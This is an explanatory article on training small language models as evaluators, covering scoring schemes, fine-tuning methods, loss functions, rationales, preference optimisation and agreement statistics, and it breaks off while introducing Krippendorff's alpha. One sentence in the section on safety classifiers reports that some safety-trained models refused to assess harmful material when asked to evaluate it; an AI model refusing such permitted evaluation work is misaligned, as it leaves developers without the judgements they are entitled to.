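# Training small language models as evaluators, and how well they transfer across input formats

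## What a small evaluator model is and what it is asked to do

A small evaluator model is a language model that scores, compares or classifies the output of other language models and is small enough to run on one or two graphics processors. Developers use evaluators to compare models, check answers in bulk and supply feedback during training, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. Many researchers say "judge" instead of "evaluator" and call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

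A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing tokens one after another. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of size: "small" here means roughly 0.6 to 14 billion. Training on large collections of text produces a model that can continue a passage. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on requests paired with good replies, produces one that answers requests. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Evaluator training starts from an instruction-tuned model, and "base model" here means that model before evaluator training begins. (Elsewhere the term often means a model before instruction tuning.)

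### The evaluator as a function

An evaluator takes in a rubric, which is the written criteria, together with a question and one or more responses to it. It gives back a verdict, with or without a rationale that explains the verdict. In symbols:

f(c, q, r₁, …, rₙ) = (v, e)

Here c is the rubric, q the question, r₁ to rₙ the responses, v the verdict and e the optional rationale. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer version with two more inputs, the type of evaluation and an optional reference answer, and one more output, suggestions for improving the response. A reference answer is a known good answer to the question, whereas reference ratings are the scores or choices, from people or a stronger model, against which researchers train or test an evaluator.

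The notation leaves out a step, because a language model has no separate inputs for c, q and r. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the evaluation as P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to be judged, C is the surrounding context and ⊕ stands for combining the two. Software inserts the rubric, question and responses into a prompt template, and the model receives the result as one string. Two templates can contain the same material but differ in input format, which includes the wording, the order of the fields and their labels. The model also returns its verdict as text, so the prompt specifies an output format, such as a digit from 1 to 5, to help the software find the score or label.

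### One answer under three schemes

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) includes an example in which a trained evaluator scores two responses to a question. A band called the Rosslyn Mountain Boys released two albums of their own, and the question is how many they would have produced had they made two more. Response A is "4". Response B is "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced", which breaks off before answering. BLEU, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference answer, gives A 0.00 and B 0.52. The trained evaluator gave A 10 and B 1, and its rationale noted that B was incomplete.

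An evaluator can judge response A under any of three evaluation schemes:

| Scheme | What the evaluator receives | What it has to decide | A sound verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Question, rubric, response A | How good is this response, from 1 to 5? | 5 |
| Pairwise | Question, rubric, responses A and B | Which response is better? | A |
| Classification | Question, rubric, response A | Is this response correct, yes or no? | Yes |

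Many systems mix the schemes. JudgeLM reads two responses and scores each one, and the response with the higher score wins. With its default prompt, *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) also collects two scores, each from 0 to 10, and converts the gap between them into a probability that B is better: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A))). If B leads by two points, that probability is about 0.65.

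Verdicts under one scheme do not reliably predict verdicts under another. Li and colleagues point out that an evaluator may give one response a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them directly. It may also prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that when preferences are inconsistent in this second way, sorting by pairwise verdicts requires comparing every pair. For 100 responses, pointwise scoring needs 100 calls, while comparing every pair needs 4,950, or 9,900 if each pair runs in both orders to cancel a preference for whichever response comes first.

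Pairwise verdicts tend to agree with people better than pointwise scores do, since the evaluator can compare the two responses with each other. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a test of 12 evaluators, three of them trained for the job, on single responses with no reference answer. When rating the same response ten times, even the most stable models gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Responses that the preference data marked as better often scored above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower.

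### Reward models, answer checkers and safety classifiers

Three other kinds of system do similar work. One is the reward model, which also scores responses, usually to steer the training of another model. Developers can compare its scores to get a pairwise preference, so the choice between scoring and pairwise comparison does not distinguish it from an evaluator. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a reward model usually writes no explanation and takes its criteria from its training data, while a prompted evaluator takes them from the prompt. Fine-tuning can blur this difference, because an evaluator trained on only one rubric may keep applying it when the prompt contains another.

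An answer checker has a narrower task. Given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, it decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as v = LLM(q, r, c), where r now stands for the reference. The checker is supposed to follow the reference even when it would have answered differently. Ordinary software can do this job when the answers are numbers or option letters.

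Safety classifiers also label text, but they label whether it breaks a content policy, and a harmful response can be accurate and well written. A general evaluator can also check for policy violations if the rubric includes them, but *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with strong safety training, or behind filtered interfaces, sometimes refused to assess harmful material.

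### Why people train small evaluators

The usual reasons for using a small evaluator instead of a commercial model are cost, privacy and a fixed version. A commercial model costs roughly N(αB_in + βB), where N is the number of judgements, B_in and B are the input and output lengths in tokens, and α and β are the prices per input and output token. This adds up quickly when a training run needs hundreds of thousands of judgements. But the cost argument is weaker than it was. In August 2026, Lushtaku and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 judgements at $0.43 with the open 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, $0.36 with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-nano and $0.47 with Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash.

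Privacy and version control are now stronger reasons to use a small evaluator. An organisation that runs the evaluator on its own machines does not send its prompts and responses to another company, and it can keep the same model for as long as it wants. Providers can change a closed model without notice or withdraw it. Lushtaku and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired after several widely used benchmarks had come to rely on it. Scores from before and after such a change are hard to compare.

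PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and Prometheus 2, the first wave of trained evaluators, appeared in 2023 and early 2024. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) traces this work to the poor match between prompted evaluators and human preferences. PandaLM had 7 billion parameters and Auto-J 13 billion. JudgeLM came in sizes from 7 to 33 billion and was trained on 100,000 examples with verdicts by GPT-4, which cost about $4,000 to produce. Training made a large difference to models of that period. Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned model from the same family as JudgeLM's base models, failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions, while JudgeLM produced them on every question. On PandaLM's human-labelled test set, Zhu and colleagues measured 65.07% agreement for the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM, 66.47% for the GPT-4 of 2023 and 59.26% for PandaLM. These figures are now out of date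 for both small models and GPT-4.

### What small models do without evaluator training

Newer small models are much better evaluators before any evaluator training, and claims about the benefits of that training must account for this. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, June 2026) provides the broadest measurement. It tested 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the LLaMA 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families, none of them fine-tuned as evaluators. Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker LLaMA-3.1-8B, which was also one of the 16 evaluators, each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each evaluator then labelled all 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect, and a program supplied the true labels by comparing each final answer with the answer key.

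Most evaluators ran with both a 10-token limit, enough for a one-word verdict, and an 8,192-token limit, enough for long reasoning. The rest ran with only one of these limits. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns give rank correlations for quality scores from 1 to 5. Rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the items in the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated.

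| Model | Parameters | Correctness, 10 tokens | Correctness, 8,192 tokens | Summaries (human ratings) | Conversations (larger models' ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.55% | 87.17% | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14B | not run | 88.24% | 0.479 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | 0.487 | 0.550 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | 0.293 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | 0.430 | 0.431 |
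| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.22% | 87.61% | 0.375 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | 0.052 | −0.034 |

Phi-4 scored highest on correctness, at 89.55%, and Qwen3-4B reached 87.81% with less than a third of the parameters. The best models also gave a readable verdict more than 99.8% of the time, so the unreadable verdicts that ruined Vicuna-13B's results in 2023 have largely disappeared. An evaluator that always wrote "Correct" would have scored about 68%, because about that share of the answers were correct. This estimate is based on the two answering models' accuracy and the size of each benchmark. Qwen3-0.6B scored no higher than this baseline with short verdicts.

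Each prompt also included the reference answer, with instructions to compare final answers and ignore the reasoning steps. This is answer checking, which a model can often do without being able to solve the problem. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder task of judging answers without a reference, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. Phi-4 scored between 67% and 71% in the three reported categories, where guessing would give 50%, and caught only 34–43% of the wrong answers. With the reference in the prompt, Phi-4 had scored 92% on problems from the same MATH benchmark. The samples and the answering models differed, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the reference helps.

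*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using the same 500 pairs of question-answering items while changing what the evaluator was given. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers) was 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.645 with neither the reference nor any background text. Part of that gain arises because a correct answer in this data repeats the reference.

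Even when shown the reference answer, the best evaluators reached only about 79.5% on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the answering model picks the likeliest ending for a short passage. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense the task requires, but that is hard to reconcile with a prompt that supplies the right option. Six of the strongest models scored within half a point of each other on this benchmark when they reasoned at length, and a majority vote among three top evaluators raised overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so they were mostly making the same mistakes. Errors in the automatic labels could produce the same pattern. The study acknowledges that there may be a few but doesn't estimate how many affect HellaSwag.

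Long reasoning helped in some domains and hurt in others. Of the thirteen models run with both output limits, eight scored higher with the short verdict in mathematics, and eight scored higher with the long one in general reasoning. With long reasoning, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.43% to 94.55% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, while Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.01% to 85.50% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's extra errors clustered on answers whose working was partly right, where the evaluator followed the working to a wrong final number and accepted it. The prompt wording also changed between the two conditions, as did the output format, which went from a single word to an explanation followed by a boxed label. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of length.

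Instructions placed before the prompt strongly affected some models. A "lenient" persona, which told the evaluator to give partial credit, cut LLaMA-3.1-8B from 86.79% to 76.59% with short verdicts but moved Qwen3-14B by only about a tenth of a point. This persona changes the grading criterion as well as the wording, so it is not purely a format change.

Models that were good at checking answers were not always good at scoring quality. Phi-4 ranked first at judging correctness but ninth of 16 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, where Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first. Laddha and colleagues take this as a sign that the two tasks require different abilities. But Phi-4's drop is weaker evidence than it appears. It missed eighth place by 0.001, and the MT-Bench ranking compared the small models' scores with those of two much larger models, not with human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries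 that people had rated, Phi-4 ranked first. LLaMA-3.1-8B is a clearer example, because it checked answers almost as well as the leaders but its conversation scores were nearly unrelated to the larger models' scores.

Other evidence suggests that small untrained models are modestly worse evaluators than large ones. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found strong alignment with human judgement mainly in models with at least 32 billion parameters, with a few smaller exceptions such as Qwen2.5 14B. Most models under 14 billion gained nothing from extra guidance in the prompt, such as worked examples. Lushtaku and colleagues compared evaluators with the choices of users on a public voting site. Qwen3.5-9B reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.12 and the best models 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers reached only 0.2 when they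 relabelled 200 items by hand. The only fine-tuned evaluator in the comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic, came last with 0.08, below the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, which is about an eighth of its size.

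## How supervised fine-tuning turns a model into an evaluator

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. To build an evaluator, developers collect questions and responses, obtain reference ratings for them, put each example into a prompt template and train the base model to produce the right output. They must also decide how to read a verdict from the trained model, and this choice can change the results as much as the training does.

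### Collecting responses and reference ratings

The responses need to vary in quality so that the model can learn to tell better ones from worse ones. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) used 97 human-written questions about the Singapore Prison Service's website. Seven small open models answered each question, which gave 679 responses. Each response received two sets of expert scores on six criteria, from −2 to 2. Wang and Lee kept both sets instead of asking the experts to agree on one, so the training data preserve some of the experts' disagreement.

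Disagreement among experts limits how closely any evaluator can match their ratings. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 expert-rated critiques of texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI safety. According to the research group Epoch AI, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. From how closely these raters agreed, the dataset's creators estimated that the best possible evaluator would reach a correlation of about 0.85 with the expert ratings.

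Public votes are cheaper but need more cleaning. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 43,827 pairs of short stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The story with more votes counts as the better one. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the winning story was also the newer one. They required at least 10 votes per story and a clear gap in votes, and they balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often than shorter ones. Models with 1 billion parameters did worse when trained on larger but less filtered sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, levelling off at 65–70% accuracy, and one of them strongly preferred the longer story.

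A stronger model can also supply the ratings. GPT-4 generated the responses, scores and rationales in the Feedback Collection, a widely used set of about 100,000 examples. An evaluator trained on this set learns to reproduce the judgments of the 2023 version of GPT-4, including its mistakes.

When questions have definite answers, software can determine the verdicts. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses per question from each of several models and marked them against the answer key. They then paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model, so the evaluator can't succeed just by recognising which model writes better answers.

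### From template to loss

The next step is to write the prompt template. For *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined many existing datasets and wrote a rubric for each, keeping the instructions given to the original human raters where available. Software fills in the template and appends the output the model should learn.

Training adjusts the model to make that output more probable. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the target output, the loss for one example is:

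L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The cross-entropy loss is lower when the model gives the target a higher probability. If the target is the single digit 4, the loss is 1.61 when the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. After each batch of examples, the training software changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

The loss is summed over only the output tokens, so the model reads the prompt but is not trained to predict it. Without this restriction, a 1,000-token prompt with a one-digit verdict would contribute 1,000 terms for predicting the prompt and one for predicting the verdict. Wang and Lee used this completion-only loss and appended the six expert scores as a line of text.

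### Adapters and 4-bit storage

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Training every parameter takes several times that, because common training methods also store a gradient and two running averages for each one. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used eight data-centre graphics processors to train every parameter of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

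Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, avoids most of this cost. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀ instead computes:

W₀x + (α/r)BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and α sets the strength of the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16,777,216 numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 adjusts 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. The gradient and running averages shrink in the same proportion. When training ends, software can add the product of B and A to W₀, so the finished evaluator runs as fast as the base model. However, each adapter can change a layer's output along only r directions.

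Quantisation stores the frozen weights with less precision so that they take up less memory. With 4 bits, each weight must take one of 16 values. *LoftQ* (2023) gives the general rule, which is to rescale the weight to lie between 0 and 1, multiply by 15 and round. If the weights range from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.3 rescales to 0.65, which is multiplied to give 9.75 and rounded to 10. Converting it back gives 0.333. Using 4 bits reduces the memory for the weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4.

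*QLoRA* (2023) combined the two methods. It spaces the 16 values unevenly, so that each covers about the same number of weights when the weights follow a bell curve. During training, the software converts the stored weights back to 16 bits whenever a calculation needs them, and it updates only the adapters. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) describes the adapters as staying in 16-bit form throughout. Wang and Lee trained their 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator with 4-bit storage, and it can run on a single consumer graphics card.

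### Scores, rationales and regression heads

The simplest output to train on is a score written as text. The model learns to write "4", and software reads the digit. This needs no rationales and no change to the model, but the loss treats the digits as unrelated labels. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) points out that if the reference score is 1, the loss penalises probability on 5 as much as probability on 2.

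Developers can also train the model on a rationale followed by the verdict. Human raters seldom write explanations, so the rationales usually come from a teacher model. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write 20 evaluations of each example and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the reference. For plain SFT, developers keep only the matching ones. This filter checks only the verdict, not the reasoning. In a pairwise comparison, a teacher that guessed would still get about 10 of the 20 right, and those rationales would all enter the training data.

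Long rationales also dilute the training signal. The loss counts every token, and in a rationale of 200 tokens only one or two state the verdict. So Wang and colleagues added training examples without rationales. When they left these out, the pairwise accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter evaluator fell from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though it still wrote rationales when tested.

A regression head replaces the written verdict with a number. Developers attach a new linear layer to the model's last internal state, and the layer outputs a single score. With numerical ratings, the loss can be the squared difference between this score and the reference. With pairs, Fein and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss:

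L = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ is the score of the preferred story, s₂ is the score of the other, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss is 0.31 if the preferred story leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The scores can rank responses, but they have no fixed meaning such as "4 out of 5".

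A regression head always returns a usable number, but it gives no explanation and its new layer starts untrained. It can also learn to predict roughly the average rating for every input, as happened with the text-encoding models described in *Let's Reason Intensively*, a researcher's blog post. Such predictions are useless for telling responses apart, but the loss partly hides this failure because the average is the best constant guess under squared error.

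### Probabilities over the digits

A prompt that asks for a single digit gives ten probabilities at once, one for each digit. Let z₀ to z₉ be the model's raw scores for the digits 0 to 9. Software converts them to probabilities that add up to 1 and ignores all other tokens:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The usual way to read a verdict is to take the most probable digit. This discards information. A response with 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 8 gets the same verdict as one with 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 6. The expected rating separates them, at 7.4 and 6.6:

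E = Σₖ k·pₖ

The expected rating is also the single guess that minimizes average squared error. For a guess v, the average squared error is Σₖ pₖ(k − v)². Its derivative with respect to v is −2Σₖ pₖ(k − v), which is zero when v = Σₖ k·pₖ, the expected rating.

Using a model's expected rating as its score can improve an evaluator without further training. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Prometheus 2, one of the early trained evaluators, its average Pearson correlation with the reference scores on four tests rose from 0.591 to 0.607. (Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.) Chiang and colleagues found a much larger gain in one of their own models, from 0.521 to 0.617.

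The software will read the expected rating E, so the model could be trained on it directly, with the loss (E − h)² for a human rating h. This loss doesn't distinguish between distributions that have the same expected rating, even very different ones. Suppose that h is 4.5. A model that puts half its probability on 0, the worst rating, and half on 9, the best, has E = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. A model that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 has E = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. The loss is zero for both, and training on this example won't change either distribution, because the derivative of the loss with respect to zₖ is 2(E − h)pₖ(k − E), which is zero for every digit k when E equals h.

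*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a loss that does distinguish the two. Instead of a single number, the target is a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the human rating:

qₖ = e^(−(k − h)²/2w²) / Σⱼ e^(−(j − h)²/2w²)

The width w determines how much credit nearby digits get. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's probabilities:

L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

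The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target exactly. Its derivative with respect to the logit zₖ is pₖ − qₖ, so training raises or lowers each digit's logit separately until the digit's probability pₖ reaches its target qₖ.

The table shows the example with h = 4.5 and w = 1. The model's distributions assign 2% of the probability to the other eight digits, since a digit with zero probability would make the loss infinite.

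| Digit | Gaussian target | Model split between 0 and 9 | Model split between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.4900 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.0025 | 0.4900 |
| 5 | 0.352 | 0.0025 | 0.4900 |
| 6 | 0.130 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 9 | 0.000 | 0.4900 | 0.0025 |
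| Expected rating | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.42 | 5.99 | 2.27 |

The Gaussian target pulls the highest and lowest ratings towards the middle of the scale, though it preserves the order of the responses. If the human rating is 9, the bell curve has no digits above 9 to balance those below. With w = 1, a model that matched the target perfectly would give an expected rating of about 8.5.

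The conceptual reasoning evaluator was trained with this loss, using a rank-16 adapter on Qwen 3.6-27B, which is larger than the "small" range. It rated unseen critiques better than its base model did. The method suited the data because the experts had given ratings but few written comments that could serve as rationales for training. Earlier work in other fields had used similar targets. *ASTAR-NTU solution to AudioMOS Challenge 2025 Track1* (2025) spread each audio rating over 20 bins with a Gaussian. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) found that assigning each image rating to just one of five levels gave a rounding error 10 to 35 times larger than spreading the rating across the levels.

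It is less clear how much the weakness of the squared-error loss matters in practice. Correlation depends only on the expected rating, and Zhang and colleagues proved that minimising squared error also maximises Pearson correlation. Many versions of the loss also include a cross-entropy term for the reference score, which discourages splitting probability between 0 and 9. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) does this for essay marks. Neither *TRACT* nor *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares the squared-error and Gaussian losses on the same data. The argument for the Gaussian loss is strongest when the probabilities themselves matter, for instance to show how unsure the evaluator is.

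### The dispute over rationales

Chiang and colleagues tested several of these options on Mistral-7B, with the Feedback Collection as training data. The figures are Pearson correlations. Feedback Bench is the official test set for that collection, with new questions and rubrics. MT-Bench contains two-turn conversations.

| Trained to produce | Verdict read as | Feedback Bench | MT-Bench | Average of four tests |
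|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as text | Written digit | 0.890 | 0.279 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4's rationale, then score | Written digit | 0.872 | 0.480 | 0.557 |
| Score, with squared error on E | Expected rating | 0.932 | 0.483 | 0.623 |
| Own rationale, then score, with squared error on E | Expected rating | 0.931 | 0.555 | 0.650 |

Adding rationales did not improve results on the test most like the training data, but it helped considerably on MT-Bench. On average, changing the loss and how the verdict was read helped more than adding rationales. With both changes in place, rationales added only 0.027. Zhang and colleagues later repeated this last comparison while training all parameters. Rationales added 0.076 for Mistral-7B but only 0.012 for the newer Qwen3-8B, which did worse with them on one of the four tests.

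A model trained on GPT-4's rationales has to rely on its own when it is in use, and the two can differ a great deal. Chiang and colleagues found that, on the training examples, the model's typical error was 0.12 points on the five-point scale when it was given GPT-4's rationale and 0.63 when it was given one it had written itself. They therefore trained in two stages. The model from the first stage wrote a new rationale for every example, the researchers replaced its score with the reference score, and they trained the original base model on the result. Without the second stage, the average correlation was 0.556 instead of 0.650.

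LitBench provides the main evidence against rationales. Fein and colleagues trained models to name the better of two stories with a single token, "A" or "B", and these models agreed with Reddit's voters about 78% of the time. When they trained models to write a rationale in the style of GPT-4.1 before the verdict, agreement fell to 72%. Models with a regression head also reached about 78%, which is not surprising, because the cross-entropy loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss if a model puts all its probability on A and B. The best prompted model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, reached 73%, and models of 7 and 8 billion parameters reached 58–60% without fine-tuning for this task.

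Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning, while useful in mathematics and programming, adds noise when a model judges which story people will enjoy. Another possible explanation is that the models trained on GPT-4.1's rationales learned to judge as it does, and GPT-4.1 itself scored only 70% on this test. The researchers do not report whether they discarded rationales that reached the wrong verdict. The mismatch that Chiang and colleagues measured may also have contributed, as may the verdict's small share of an output hundreds of tokens long. Accuracy with rationales rose with model size, up to 74%, whereas the models that answered with one token did about as well at 1 billion parameters as at 8 billion.

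The LitBench result is also specific to one kind of writing. The best LitBench model was tested on five other sets of writing comparisons, which consist largely of edited drafts of AI-written text. Guessing would score 50% on these sets, and the model scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. When it ranked new stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, people agreed with its choice of the better story 56% of the time.

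Tests of prompted models give rationales more support. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most models became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation, though the strongest remained consistent or improved on difficult comparisons. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that letting Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters reason first gave the best accuracy for less than twice the computation. On the conceptual arguments, reasoning did not usually improve ratings. None of these models had evaluator training, so the results are evidence on whether it helps to reason before judging, but little evidence on whether it helps to imitate another model's reasoning, as SFT on a teacher's rationales requires.

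Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *JudgeLRM* that, across different evaluation tasks, SFT helped less as the share of examples that needed reasoning grew. Rationales therefore seem most useful when the evaluator has to reason, but SFT seems to be a weak way to teach reasoning.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

SFT trains the model only on correct outputs. For a one-token verdict this hardly matters, because raising the probability of "A" lowers that of "B". But when the model also writes a rationale, the training data contains no explanations that sound reasonable and end in the wrong verdict, so the model gets no direct signal to avoid writing them.

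Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one good and one bad. For an evaluator, the good output y⁺ is a rationale with the right verdict, and the bad output y⁻ is a rationale with the wrong one. The evaluations that SFT would discard become useful. The loss is:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

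Here π is the probability the model in training gives an output, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model. The loss falls as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that this is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score, so developers do not need to train a separate scoring model.

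The loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall even when the good output becomes less probable, as long as the bad one drops further. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by adding the ordinary SFT loss on the good output. For their 8-billion-parameter evaluator, SFT alone raised average pairwise accuracy from 71.3% to 73.2%, and the full recipe raised it to 80.9%.

SFT outperforms DPO on some measures. Singh and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and a combination of the two on three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. When they retrained the evaluators on responses from newer, stronger models, those trained with DPO improved the most, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and those trained with SFT improved little. But SFT evaluators usually lost the least accuracy on questions that had not appeared in training.

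Reinforcement learning needs no teacher rationales. For each training prompt, the evaluator writes several rationales, each with a verdict, and a rule assigns each output a reward. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The model therefore learns from outputs it has just generated, including its mistakes, whereas SFT and the usual form of DPO use outputs collected beforehand.

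The simplest reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for anything else, but this again ignores the distance between scores. If the reference score is 5, a verdict of 4 earns no more than a verdict of 1. Zhang and colleagues based the reward on the expected rating instead. Suppose one rationale leads the model to assign a probability of 0.9 to 5 and 0.1 to 4, and another leads it to assign 0.8 to 5 and 0.2 to 4. The model writes 5 in both cases and earns the same simple reward. The squared errors of the expected ratings are 0.01 and 0.04, so the first rationale earns the higher reward under the new method.

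They started from a Mistral-7B evaluator trained with the two-stage method, which had an average correlation of 0.632 in their tests. Further training raised this to 0.641 with the simple reward and 0.679 with the new one. A reward based on the squared error of the most probable digit reached only 0.634, so the improvement came from using the whole distribution. Almost all of the improvement was on the three tests that differed from the training data. On Feedback Bench, the correlation fell from 0.937 with the simple reward to 0.932 with the new one.

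SFT was still worth doing before reinforcement learning. The base Mistral-7B needed a short warm-up to follow the required output format, and reinforcement learning after that warm-up reached only 0.588, lower than the SFT evaluator's score without reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison outside evaluation that also supports starting with SFT. Software bugs accounted for some of the reported advantages of more elaborate methods, and plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning did best once the researchers fixed the bugs.

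## How agreement with human ratings is measured

To test an evaluator, researchers collect human ratings of responses that were not in its training data and compare them with the evaluator's scores. They can compare the scores themselves or only how they rank the responses. An evaluator may do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

### Statistics for scores and labels

Suppose that people give four responses the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that a strict evaluator gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of responses on which the two scores match:

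p_o = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[hᵢ = eᵢ]

Here hᵢ is the human score for response i, eᵢ is the evaluator's score and N is the number of responses. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The strict evaluator's scores never match the human scores, so its exact agreement is 0.

Two raters will sometimes match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting p_c, the agreement to expect if both raters used each score as often as they did but assigned the scores at random:

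κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c), where p_c = Σₖ Pₕ(k)Pₑ(k)

Pₕ(k) and Pₑ(k) are the shares of human and evaluator ratings equal to k. In the example, both raters use each of the scores 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time, so p_c = 3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Kappa is −0.1875/0.8125, or about −0.23, which means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa uses squared differences instead:

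κ_w = 1 − [(1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − eᵢ)²] / [(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (hᵢ − eⱼ)²]

The numerator is the average squared difference between the human and evaluator scores for the same response, which is 1 here. The denominator is the average squared difference over all 16 ways to pair a human score with an evaluator score, which is 3.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

Krippendorff's alpha is built in a similar way. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the formula for scores from 1 to 5:

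α = 1 − D_o / D_e

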